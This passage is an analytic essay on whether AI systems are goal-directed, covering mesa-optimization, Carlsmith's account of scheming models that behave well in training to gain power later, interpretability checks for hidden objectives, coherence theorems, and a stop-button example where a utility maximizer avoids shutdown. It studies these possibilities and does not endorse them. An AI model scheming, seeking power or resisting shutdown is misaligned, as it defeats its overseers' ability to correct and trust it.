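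Barnett's redefinition is in some tension with his argument that people look like optimizers only because we lack a better model of the brain. If having a goal depends on what our best model is, the key-collecting network would lose its goal as soon as someone worked out its wall-following rule, even though its behavior would not change. Barnett could answer that "it goes for keys" is still a useful summary for someone who knows the rule. But then the test is whether a description in terms of goals predicts behavior well, even if a better one exists.

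In another comment, Mikulik argued that almost any description of a system as an agent with an objective is what programmers call a leaky abstraction, a simplification that breaks down in some cases. If you know that the system makes decisions by evaluating some quantity internally, you can expect the description to fail wherever that evaluation doesn't connect properly to the rest of the system. For example, if the system's learned model of its environment is wrong in a new place, its objective won't predict what it does there. If you know only that the system behaves as if it optimizes the quantity, you don't know why the description has worked so far, so you can't tell when it will stop working. Mikulik wasn't convinced that his rebuttal was correct, but he was wary of discarding assumptions about internal structure before anyone had shown that they were unhelpful.

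The middle level has a drawback. The lander's behavior in training fits both "it heads for landing pads" and "it heads for red ground", and the intentional stance gives no way to choose between them until someone tests the lander with a blue pad. Knowing the lander's rules would show which description is right before any such test.

Structural definitions have unclear cases too. Mikulik's example was the DQN agent, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. He thought this might count as rudimentary optimization, since the estimates arguably represent the agent's objective. An agent trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, is supposed to score well on an objective but not to represent it in that way. Mikulik said he was quite confused about the status of DQN and suggested that someone compare the two kinds of agent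 by how coherent their preferences appear from their choices. If DQN agents turned out no more coherent than PPO agents, that would be some evidence that an explicit objective of this sort matters less than the 2019 paper assumed.

### An hour of planning a day

The commenter who told the prison story split Bob's daily hour of work on his escape into two parts. Bob spends about 30 minutes, scattered through the day, watching the guards and exploring the building. He spends another 30 minutes before sleeping sitting in his cell and thinking hard about how to get out.

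The commenter argued that Alice, who thinks about escape all day, will find a good plan sooner than Bob, but not exponentially sooner. As an invented example, suppose a workable plan takes 300 hours. Alice, at ten hours a day, has one after a month, and Bob, at one hour a day, has one after ten months. For a prison that has to hold both of them for years, the difference is small. The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behavior, rather than whether it explains all of it.

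So an hour of planning a day can be enough to make someone dangerous, but the example depends on Bob remembering his plan from one day to the next and acting on it when the opportunity comes. A system that planned occasionally but kept nothing from one occasion to the next, or whose plans never influenced its other behavior, would not be dangerous in the same way.

The story was a reply to Barnett, who had said that explicit optimization accounts for very little of what people do. Barnett asked readers to imagine evolution trying to keep humans aligned with genetic fitness. If it modeled us as maximizing some quantity, it would make predictable errors and wouldn't get very far. He called this a "low resolution model" that more detailed ones should replace. Barnett and the commenter could both be right, because they had different tasks in mind. A prison architect has to plan for the hour when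 Bob is most dangerous, while someone trying to stop Bob from wanting to escape also has to understand the rest of his day.

Shah didn't think the two disagreed, since he took Barnett to be asking for a wider term to cover systems like Bob.

### Looking for an objective in the weights

Shah doubted that researchers could make a system like Bob safe by using interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing, to find and check a mesa-objective in its weights. He didn't go into detail, but the plan could fail in at least two ways. A tool that looks for the one thing Bob maximizes might report his liking for books and company, which explains most of his behavior, and miss his escape plan. A tool that looks only at his planning would find his wish to escape but not what sustains it, such as boredom or a grudge against a guard. That wish might disappear if he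 got a job in the library, or another might replace it. Either tool would return a plausible objective, with no obvious sign to researchers that it was incomplete.

This seems to me to be an argument against only one use of interpretability. An architect who can't fully describe what Bob wants would still benefit from knowing that Bob spends every evening thinking about the guards' schedule. Researchers could likewise look for episodes of planning, or for signs that a network is keeping track of its overseers, without assuming that it has a single objective. But they would lose the assurance the original plan seemed to offer, that checking one objective would tell them what the system will aim for in every situation.

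Mikulik thought the chance of finding explicit objectives in AI systems depended on where progress in AI came from. If it came mainly from larger models and more computing power, with a simple overall design, he expected the systems to represent objectives roughly the way humans do. If it came mainly from systems that engineers build from many specialized parts, including one for search, he expected more explicit objectives. He tentatively thought that the second kind would be safer and easier to interpret, but that the first would give better results with enough computing power. Large language models are much closer to the first kind, since they are mostly stacks of nearly identical layers.

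### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later developed a similar distinction in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power afterward. He assumes throughout that we can predict certain advanced AI systems well by treating them as if they pursue goals and reason about how to achieve them. He leaves the underlying mechanism open, so his starting point is close to Shah's middle level. He then describes two forms that such a system could take.

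In clean goal-directedness, a system's cognition divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, using a model of the world and reasoning about means and ends. Training could redirect the same engine by changing what is in the slot. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. This makes it much harder to separate the system's ultimate goals from its instrumental ones, or either from its beliefs and abilities.

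A system at Shah's most specific level would be a clear case of clean goal-directedness, but a messy system can have the wrong goal without reaching that level. Carlsmith said he wasn't fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness. The distinction is hard to draw partly because even the cleanest program consists of small computations that don't look goal-directed on their own.

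Carlsmith connected messiness with what philosophers call "sphexish" behavior, after a digger wasp known for repeating a fixed routine when someone interferes with it. A sphexish system seems to pursue a goal, but its heuristics stop serving that goal once circumstances change a little. He regarded sphexishness as a matter of degree and placed humans somewhere in the middle. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first attempt after hearing it described. But they also find themselves taking a cookie without having decided to, and many follow a rule like "honesty is the best policy" without calculating each time whether it serves their aims.

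Training in varied environments could push AI systems toward explicit reasoning, much as Hubinger and colleagues had argued for search, while pressure to be fast and efficient within a limited range of situations could push them toward heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in a cryptocurrency market. Because every mind has limited resources and experience, Carlsmith found it plausible that even somewhat superhuman AI systems would remain sphexish to some extent.

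Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who posts under the name ricraz, also treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree in *ricraz's shortform*. In a 2024 comment he proposed studying a hierarchy of "subagents", each made of heuristics and smaller subagents, that become more goal-directed toward the top. He noted that Marvin Minsky had described intelligence this way in *The Society of Mind*. Ngo was criticizing shard theory, which explains a system's values in terms of many small influences called shards. Its proponents had estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo was more interested in what forms when such pieces combine. If he is right, a single network could contain both simple reflexes and structures that plan, and the question of whether the network as a whole is goal-directed may not have a useful answer.

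Carlsmith thought messy goal-directedness was quite compatible with AI systems seeking power, and pointed to humans as evidence. But he also thought that if goals and abilities are mixed together, a small adjustment in training can't simply give a capable system a new goal. Turning a well-behaved model into a schemer might require changing its heuristics, its tastes and what it pays attention to.

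A schemer might also be worse at its training tasks. Carlsmith compared two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, and the other loves doing the work efficiently. The advocate would probably do the job less well, despite his best efforts, because horror and pity would distract him. Carlsmith acknowledged that plenty of people work well for purely instrumental reasons, including spies inside governments they despise, so the effect may be small in AI systems.

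He also saw some reason to think that scheming requires cleaner goals than other kinds of good performance. A model trained to be a helpful assistant could earn much of its reward through good habits. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will lead to power, and it has to be ready to stop when the time comes. AlphaStar adapts to its opponents in ways that reliably win games of StarCraft, but it is brittle in other respects. It would have to be far more goal-directed than it is to play well *because* winning served a long-term plan for power.

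Shah's middle level therefore covers systems that differ greatly in how much strategic reasoning we should expect from them. It drops the assumption of internal search but still assumes that a system's behavior in new situations has some consistent direction. Carlsmith imagined a skeptic who rejects even this assumption. The skeptic accepts that a model reliably gets high reward in training and will call it goal-directed as a figure of speech, but makes no prediction about what it will do elsewhere. Carlsmith thought that standard arguments about AI risk need a stronger assumption than the skeptic allows, namely that systems reason strategically about how to achieve their goals. He wasn't sure whether that assumption was justified. He listed confusions about goal-directedness, particularly the habit of picturing advanced AI systems as maximizers of expected utility, among his top candidates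 for how thinking about alignment might be substantially misguided.

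## Why coherence theorems do not force goal-directed behavior

People picture advanced AI systems as maximizers of expected utility partly because of coherence theorems. These theorems show that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In December 2018, six months before the mesa-optimization paper came out, Shah argued that the theorems do not prove that every highly capable system must pursue goals. If they did, the dispute about internal search would matter much less, because a powerful network would have a goal whatever was going on inside it.

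### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the money pump

The best-known coherence theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
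- Transitivity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

If and only if all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ that gives each outcome $o_i$ a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

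$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ in lottery $L$. Suppose an apple has utility 10, a banana 6 and a cherry 0. A coin flip between the apple and the cherry has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would rather have the banana. If the chance of the apple rises to 70%, the gamble has an expected utility of 7 and the agent takes it.

Shah later described the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes records its choice in every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over the same outcomes, and the theorem reduces every choice among them to ten numbers. It does not restrict what the outcomes are or which one gets the highest number.

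The usual argument for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that doesn't can lose things it values for nothing in return. Suppose you prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. You start with an apple. A trader offers you a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. If you accept every time, you end up with your apple back and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. No utility function fits your preferences, because it would need $u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{banana}) > u(\text{cherry}) > u(\text{apple})$.

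The money pump is separate from the theorem. It is an argument for accepting one of the axioms, and philosophers have devised similar arguments for the others.

### Shah's construction

The argument that Shah attacked runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that violates the axioms will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another one it could have followed.
2. If humans could notice such a failure in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too and fix it.
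3. So a superintelligent agent will look to us like a maximizer of expected utility.
4. Maximizers of expected utility pursue goals. They acquire resources and resist being turned off, and if their utility function is even slightly wrong, the results can be catastrophic.
5. So a superintelligent agent will be dangerous unless its utility function is exactly right.

Shah drew the first three steps from writings by Yudkowsky, who had argued that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. Shah allowed that an agent might leave a failure alone because fixing it isn't worth the trouble, but even then we shouldn't expect to find a failure we could exploit. He objected to the fourth step.

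Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after any universe-history, a complete sequence of observations and actions up to that point. Shah defined a utility function for taking action $a$ after history $h$:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, and nothing can earn more than that. So whatever the agent does, it maximizes $U$.

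For example, take a machine that presses one of two buttons, left or right, and then presses one again. Its policy is to press left first and then whichever button it didn't press the first time. The four possible sequences score as follows:

| First press | Second press | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| left | right | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| left | left | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| right | left | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| right | right | 0 + 0 = 0 |

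The machine's actual behavior, left and then right, gets the highest total. If it had a different policy, we would write a different table that gave that policy the highest total. The method works equally well for the victim of the money pump. If the victim's policy is to accept all three of the trader's offers, doing so scores 3 and refusing any of them scores less.

Hubinger and colleagues later used the same construction to assign a behavioral objective to a brick. In Shah's version, it means that "this agent maximizes expected utility" is true of everything, so the statement can't be used to predict anything without further information about the utility function.

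Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. He liked a commenter's suggestion that it could be a random number generator wired to some motors. Fernandez explains in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that such a robot maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its actual twitching leads to and 0 to everything else. If the motors happen to jerk left, left and right, and the robot then breaks down, that whole sequence gets 1.

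This robot is different from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. A superintelligent machine with that goal might guard its power supply and stop people from switching it off, and Shah agreed that it would be dangerous. But a random number generator does none of this. A trader can't money-pump it either, since it has no preferences in the ordinary sense to exploit.

Shah responded to an objection that the twitching robot isn't intelligent by saying that in principle it could be. The robot might have an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about many different outcomes, without any of this knowledge affecting its motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but argued that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

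*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, restates Shah's reasoning without relying on the details of the construction. Coherence arguments don't exclude any behavior, including behavior that isn't goal-directed, so they don't imply goal-directedness. This holds under any definition of "goal-directed" that doesn't apply to all behavior, which is useful because there was no agreed definition.

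Every policy maximizes some utility function over histories, so finding a utility function that fits an agent's behavior isn't enough to show that the agent has goals. This doesn't establish how likely real AI systems are to have goals. Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed agents, for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

He also made an exception that matters for the later debate about mesa-optimizers. If an agent contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it, he expected goal-directed behavior most of the time, because a function that somebody or something has to write down must be fairly simple. The twitching robot's utility function, by contrast, is just a record of its twitches. So "maximizes expected utility" is much better evidence that a system has goals when it describes what happens inside the system than when it only describes the system's behavior.

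The same difference affects the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. People who make this claim usually imagine an error about an important concept, such as whether humans care about their experiences being real. But suppose a utility function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which you needlessly stub your toe. This function is also slightly wrong, but the worst result of its error is that you stub your toe.

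Fernandez accepted that being a maximizer doesn't imply having goals, but argued that if it is a good idea *for you* to model an agent as a maximizer of expected utility, its behavior will seem goal-directed to you. Modeling the twitching robot this way isn't useful, because you have to know the twitches before you can write down the utility function. Fernandez's claim is close to the intentional stance, and Shah replied that he had already considered and rejected such an account in his previous post. Even if Fernandez is right, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will be useful for any particular system.

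### A policy that ends the episode early

Shah credited the construction to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018). A co-author of that paper pointed out in the comments that Shah's version was slightly different and could fail.

The failure occurs when an agent's actions affect how long it gets to act. Imagine an episode of at most ten steps. The policy is to press a stop button at step 1, which ends the episode, but if for some reason the agent were still running, the policy also specifies what it would do at each of the other nine steps. Under Shah's $U$, following the policy earns 1 and then the episode is over. An agent that ignores the stop button at step 1 earns 0 for that step and can then do exactly what the policy prescribes for the remaining nine:

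$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{follow the policy}} \;<\; \underbrace{0 + 9}_{\text{deviate once, then follow it}}$$

So the policy doesn't maximize the utility function that was supposed to fit it. An agent that maximized that function would avoid the stop button to collect more utility. The construction was meant to show that an agent need not behave this way.

The repair is to give zero at every step after a deviation as well:

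$$U'(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ and every earlier action in } h \text{ follow the policy} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Now pressing the stop button earns 1, and ignoring it earns 0 for all ten steps. More generally, an agent that first deviates from the policy at step $k$ keeps its $k-1$ points and never gets another, while an agent that follows the policy has at least $k$. Shah accepted the correction. He had assumed that the agent runs forever, in which case both versions work.

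Leike and colleagues had proposed training agents on a reward function learned from human feedback, and they used the device more hopefully, to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If $H$ is not empty, you can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$, and an optimal agent will then behave well. They added that a reward model might be unable to represent this function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback.

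Shah's construction has the same limitation. It shows that a harmless utility function exists, but not that any training process would find a useful agent that maximizes it. The co-author who raised the caveat called Shah's thesis correct and highly valuable, but thought that taking complexity into account would restore most of the argument Shah was criticizing. A policy that responds to every history in an arbitrary way is a giant lookup table. Even if the agent observes only a yes or a no at each step, there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any agent that anyone builds must follow some shorter rule.

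That excludes most arbitrary policies, but a shorter rule need not be a goal. The twitching robot, for example, needs almost no memory. Shah agreed with the broader point that efficiency might favor goals but treated it as a separate argument.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a more recent post that defends Shah's view, uses the construction to describe agents that would be useful without being dangerous maximizers. It starts with a trading agent that cares only about profit. A second agent gets utility 1 for making the same trade the first would make if that trade is legal, and for making no trade if it is illegal. The second agent maximizes a valid utility function, and it would forgo any profit that requires a crime.

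The second agent would be nearly as competitive as the first, so an agent can be useful and coherent without being willing to do anything for profit. But it copies the first agent in every other respect, including any legal ways of gaining power, and building it requires knowing what the first agent would do. The post suggests training an unconstrained agent first and then training another to imitate it within limits, at perhaps twice the cost. It acknowledges that this doesn't help if the first agent is dangerous enough to kill you before you can copy it.

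### World states and universe-histories

A natural objection to Shah's construction is that it changes what counts as an outcome. In the money pump, the outcomes are pieces of fruit. If an outcome is instead a whole history, the victim might like histories in which fruit is traded in a circle, and then the trades are not a mistake. One commenter told Shah that Yudkowsky clearly had states of the world in mind, since none of his examples of circular preferences would be circular if utility could be defined over histories.

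Shah agreed. The theorem applies to any set of outcomes, and his point was that using world states as the outcomes is an additional assumption, which people had been making by intuition. He also doubted that this assumption would save the argument unless the world states were very coarse and included only the features humans care about.

Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) pointed out that the axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about how agents visibly behave over time. To connect the two, you have to decide what the agent has preferences over. Ngo considered two options, snapshots of the world at an instant and complete trajectories of the world. He later lost confidence that these two definitions were useful, but still stood by the post's overall argument.

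His test case, from Yudkowsky, is a traveler who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying \$50 for each leg. This looks incoherent if the traveler has preferences over snapshots, because the traveler has spent \$150 to end up back at the start. But a traveler with preferences over trajectories may have wanted exactly this trip. If preferences can be over trajectories, no observed behavior is ever incoherent, which is Shah's result again.

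So the claim that advanced agents will look coherent has content only if they care about snapshots. But Ngo thought this would exclude some reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot contains enough information to tell whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or falsified. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who think that promises or duties matter in themselves also care about what they did along the way. Ngo knew of no coherence theorem that requires an agent to care about snapshots instead, and of no compelling argument that advanced AI systems would.

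Another problem with snapshots is that our traveler never returns to the original state. The sun has moved, and the traveler is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. Every choice is therefore between new outcomes, so no sequence of choices can contradict itself. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, most people would call you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing the first offer. We judge that this memory doesn't matter, but the axioms permit an agent to care about it a great deal.

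In a revised version of the post, Ngo added two more ways for any behavior to count as coherent. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without contradicting its preferences. And if we don't know what an agent believes, we can invent beliefs that make its actions sensible. For example, the traveler might think there is a prize for visiting all three cities in order. To exclude these cases, we have to assume that the agent isn't indifferent too often and that its beliefs are reasonable, but neither "too often" nor "reasonable" has an exact meaning. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

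Wei Dai suggested repairing the coherence argument by grouping trajectories together when no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to care about the difference between them. Two different random sequences of twitches would then count as the same outcome, so no utility function over outcomes could give the highest value to the robot's actual twitches alone, and Shah's construction would no longer work.

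Dai's version of the claim isn't vacuous and is arguably closer to what Yudkowsky meant, but it doesn't make the twitching robot incoherent. If every sequence of twitches leads to the same outcome, an agent that is indifferent between them can twitch in any way and still be coherent, which is the first of Ngo's extra problems. Dai's version also depends on knowing what the optimization processes in our world optimize for. Ngo answered that once you argue from facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't add much.

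Dai was more concerned about fairness to Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had distinguished between being cognitively powerful and being highly optimized, and had described how one might build a powerful system that wouldn't look coherent. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75% that any agent powerful enough to threaten human existence would have been through strong, general optimization. Since he gave a probability instead of claiming a proof, he probably didn't believe that coherence follows from intelligence by mathematics alone. Shah wasn't sure what "optimized" meant here. He said that readers still came away with the stronger claim that it does, and that this was a common implicit belief among people working on AI safety.

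Another critic accepted Shah's narrow point but considered the slogan "all behavior can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility" wildly misleading, because in practice we usually know what a system's limited resources are and can often find out what it would do in new situations. For example, a bacterium swimming in search of food has to spend its energy efficiently. Applying a coherence theorem to it yields real predictions, and if they were wrong, we would learn something about bacteria. Shah agreed. He was objecting to people who have no system to examine yet and try to infer that a future one will be dangerous just from knowing it will be intelligent.

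### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post and thought he had refuted something Yudkowsky never claimed. On her reading, the theorems start from an agent that has goals and show that expected utility is the correct mathematical model for it. Shah had shown that an agent doesn't necessarily have goals just because a utility function can describe it.

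This reading fits at least one of the texts people cite, Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a common source for the idea that AI systems will acquire resources and protect their utility functions. The paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, then argues that such a system will turn its goals into a utility function. Shah had made the same observation, and he agreed with Kosoy that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think. They disagreed mainly about whether others had understood this.

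On Kosoy's reading, the theorems are correct but of little use for predicting which systems will be dangerous, because you can apply them only to a system you already know has goals. She didn't think they helped much even then, because without further constraints almost anything maximizes something. She concluded that researchers should look for a mathematical setting better suited to goal-directed behavior. The model of reasoning she was developing didn't look like maximizing expected utility.

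Comparing a bitcoin miner with a plain hasher helps to show what is missing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, suggested this pair. The miner combines a batch of transactions with one number after another, computes a hash for each combination, and stops when it finds a hash below a target. The plain hasher would compute the same hashes in the same order but never compare them with anything.

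We can write a utility function for each machine that gives 1 to every step it takes, so we can't tell which one is looking for something just by knowing that both are maximizers. We could find out by making the target easier, which would make the miner stop sooner but wouldn't affect the hasher. The miner even seems to fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since it tries candidates and checks them against a stored criterion. Yet it won't try to get more electricity or resist being unplugged. A maximizer will seek power only if its options and understanding of the world extend well beyond hashes.

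### Thornley's objection to the first premise

Shah had not disputed the argument's first premise. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley did, claiming that there are no coherence theorems. People in AI safety had cited such theorems to show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley meant that no theorem establishes this. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none.

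Thornley reviewed the results usually listed as coherence theorems. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey derive a utility function from a set of axioms, and none of them involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for responding to observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some suitable assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

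Thornley considered completeness the weak point. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. You might be indifferent, in which case adding a dollar to the egg should make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer, because if a maximizer has no preference between two options, their utilities are equal, and any small addition to one breaks the tie.

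There is a money pump for this too. Let $A$ be the egg, $A^-$ the same egg with a dollar less, and $B$ the album. You start with $A$ and swap it for $B$, since you don't prefer $A$. Then you swap $B$ for $A^-$, since you don't prefer $B$. You now have something strictly worse than what you started with. But your preferences never forced you to swap. You can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down, so after giving up $A$, you keep the album.

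Thornley showed that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule protects it from every money pump for completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. If completeness doesn't hold, those arguments don't show that advanced AI systems would satisfy the other axioms.

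Avoiding losses is also different from taking every available gain. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, an imagined conversation with an alignment researcher, the character representing Wentworth says you can't conclude that a system has a utility function just because you can't pump resources out of it. You must also assume that it won't pass up certain gains. Wentworth had suggested trading only for things you strictly prefer. This rule protects you from the pump above, but if someone offers you the album for your egg and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, you will refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. Thornley's rule permits both swaps, so an agent that sees them coming can take them.

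Shah disagreed with Thornley's headline claim that there are no coherence theorems. Thornley had said that theorems, unlike money-pump arguments, require no substantive assumptions, and Shah answered that every theorem has the form "if X, then Y". He then proved a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no series of trades can return it to its starting world at a loss. Then it can't prefer world B to A, C to B, and A to C. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that the theorem excludes only circular preferences and doesn't produce a utility function. Shah conceded that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd. He also thought his section on agents without preferences had already made the point about completeness.

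Shah's claim that every agent maximizes some utility function is compatible with Thornley's description of agents that don't maximize any, because the two use different definitions of outcomes. Thornley's agent has a gap between the egg and the album, and no assignment of numbers to those two things reproduces its attitude. But its rule depends on what it turned down earlier, so its behavior is a policy over histories, and Shah's construction fits that policy as well as any other. We can use the theorem to predict what an agent will do only if we define outcomes narrowly enough that some agents would violate the axioms, and a sensible agent may then be one of them.

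They agreed that, for AI risk, this means you need some other reason to think an AI system will be goal-directed. Shah thought there were plausible ones.

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied that Shah's objection had missed the argument entirely. He said that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go in circles. Training would therefore remove a strong preference for circular histories long before that preference could explain any of a system's behavior. He pointed to that year's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents had worked effectively toward a result instead of developing arbitrary preferences about each small decision.

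A commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, which needs a justification. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had given a good reason for the first part, but that reason is a prediction about how developers will train AI systems. As an example of agents that don't care about outcomes in this way, the commenter described high-school students trading in a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they end up with and only want the price on the screen to show their favorite numbers, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone else objected that these students would soon run out of money and leave the trading to people who do care about it, so the market as a whole would become coherent even if most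 of its members had no interest in coherence.

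## What else could make AI systems goal-directed

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), which attacked the argument from the theorems, Shah separated two reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. He rejected the first, that intelligence alone implies goals, but he didn't claim that AI systems would have none. The following month he took up the second, that people are likely to build systems with goals. The difference matters because if the only reason for goals is that developers follow incentives, developers could decide to build something else. Other researchers have looked for the argument's missing premise in what typical goals have in common, in the pressure on inconsistent agents to become consistent, and in the way developers train AI systems.

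### Goals because they are useful

The simplest argument is that people have goals and will pay for AI systems that help achieve them. Shah pointed out in January 2019 that this argument is about a person and an AI system taken together. Suppose you tell the system each morning what to do, and it makes and carries out plans that end that evening. The two of you can pursue a goal for years, although the system never has a goal that lasts longer than a day. Shah didn't consider this safe, since a powerful enough planner could do great harm in a day. The arrangement also may not last, because if the system is much more intelligent than you, you will get better results by leaving most decisions to it. It may then look goal-directed on its own.

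A system that aims at a goal can also find methods that nobody taught it. Shah's example was move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. He thought this was a good argument because he knew of few other ways to exceed human performance. But developers might instead train a system to reason as people do and then let it think for much longer than a person could. They could also build a system that stays uncertain about what its users want and asks them when its options differ a lot.

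Shah gave less weight to the fact that humans, the only clear example of general intelligence at the time, pursue goals. Humans are only one example, or one of a few if you count octopuses and other clever animals with a very different evolutionary history. Evolution produced all of them, and developers don't have to imitate it. Another argument was that goals make a system predictable, in the way that you can predict Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess without being able to predict his moves. Shah couldn't see why this was a reason to build goal-directed systems if the predictable outcome was a catastrophe.

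Wei Dai thought there were further reasons to build goal-directed agents. A group of people could cooperate by creating an agent whose goal verifiably combines their values. People might also trust an agent with explicit values more than one controlled by a distant stranger. In the comments under a later post by Shah, Dai added that goal-directed agents are efficient without special effort, while designers of an alternative have to make it both efficient and safe. Competition may then push those designers back toward something close to a goal-directed agent. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. He hoped this would persuade developers to accept alternatives, but acknowledged that they might underestimate the danger or feel that they were in a race.

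Alternatives to goal-directed AI may still have goals. Shah had suggested imitation as a way to get useful behavior without them. Dai objected that to predict what a goal-directed person would do in an unfamiliar situation, the imitator seemingly has to reason in the same way toward the same goal. Shah answered with an example of someone who pursues X and then switches to Y. If an assistant that keeps learning from this person also switches, it was never aiming at X and had no reason to prevent the switch. If the assistant finds a new kind of resource, it can check whether the person wants it before taking any.

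This answer applies only to an assistant that continues learning. Shah agreed with another commenter that a network trained once to copy someone pursuing X would probably keep pursuing X.

Shah had a similar disagreement with Vanessa Kosoy about planning. He pointed out that Google Maps makes plans and doesn't try to acquire anything. Kosoy considered the example irrelevant, because Google Maps works only within a model its developers supplied. She was concerned with systems that learn a detailed model of the world for themselves, and she argued that any such model will imply that resources are useful for achieving things. She didn't think having a person carry out the plans would help much, because a person who follows a plan without understanding it is just an extension of the system, and one who does understand it might as well let the system carry it out.

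Kosoy's argument doesn't apply to Shah's twitching robot, which could know that resources are useful and never act on that knowledge. But nobody has a use for that robot, and people will want a planner because its knowledge affects what happens. Her argument is therefore much stronger when combined with the argument from usefulness.

The argument from usefulness is entirely empirical because it depends on what people want, what they will pay for, and how well the alternatives work. Shah thought it quite likely that AI systems would be goal-directed by default for economic reasons, so he wanted researchers to look for alternative designs that keep most of the benefits. One such design was a collection of services in which a planner works out what to do over the next hour and a separate system carries out one step at a time.

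### Simple and typical utility functions

Every behavior maximizes some utility function, but most of these functions are bizarre. If real AI systems have simple or typical utility functions, we may be able to say more about what they will do. In one attempt to exclude the bizarre functions, Dai proposed grouping together histories that nothing in our part of the universe cares to distinguish.

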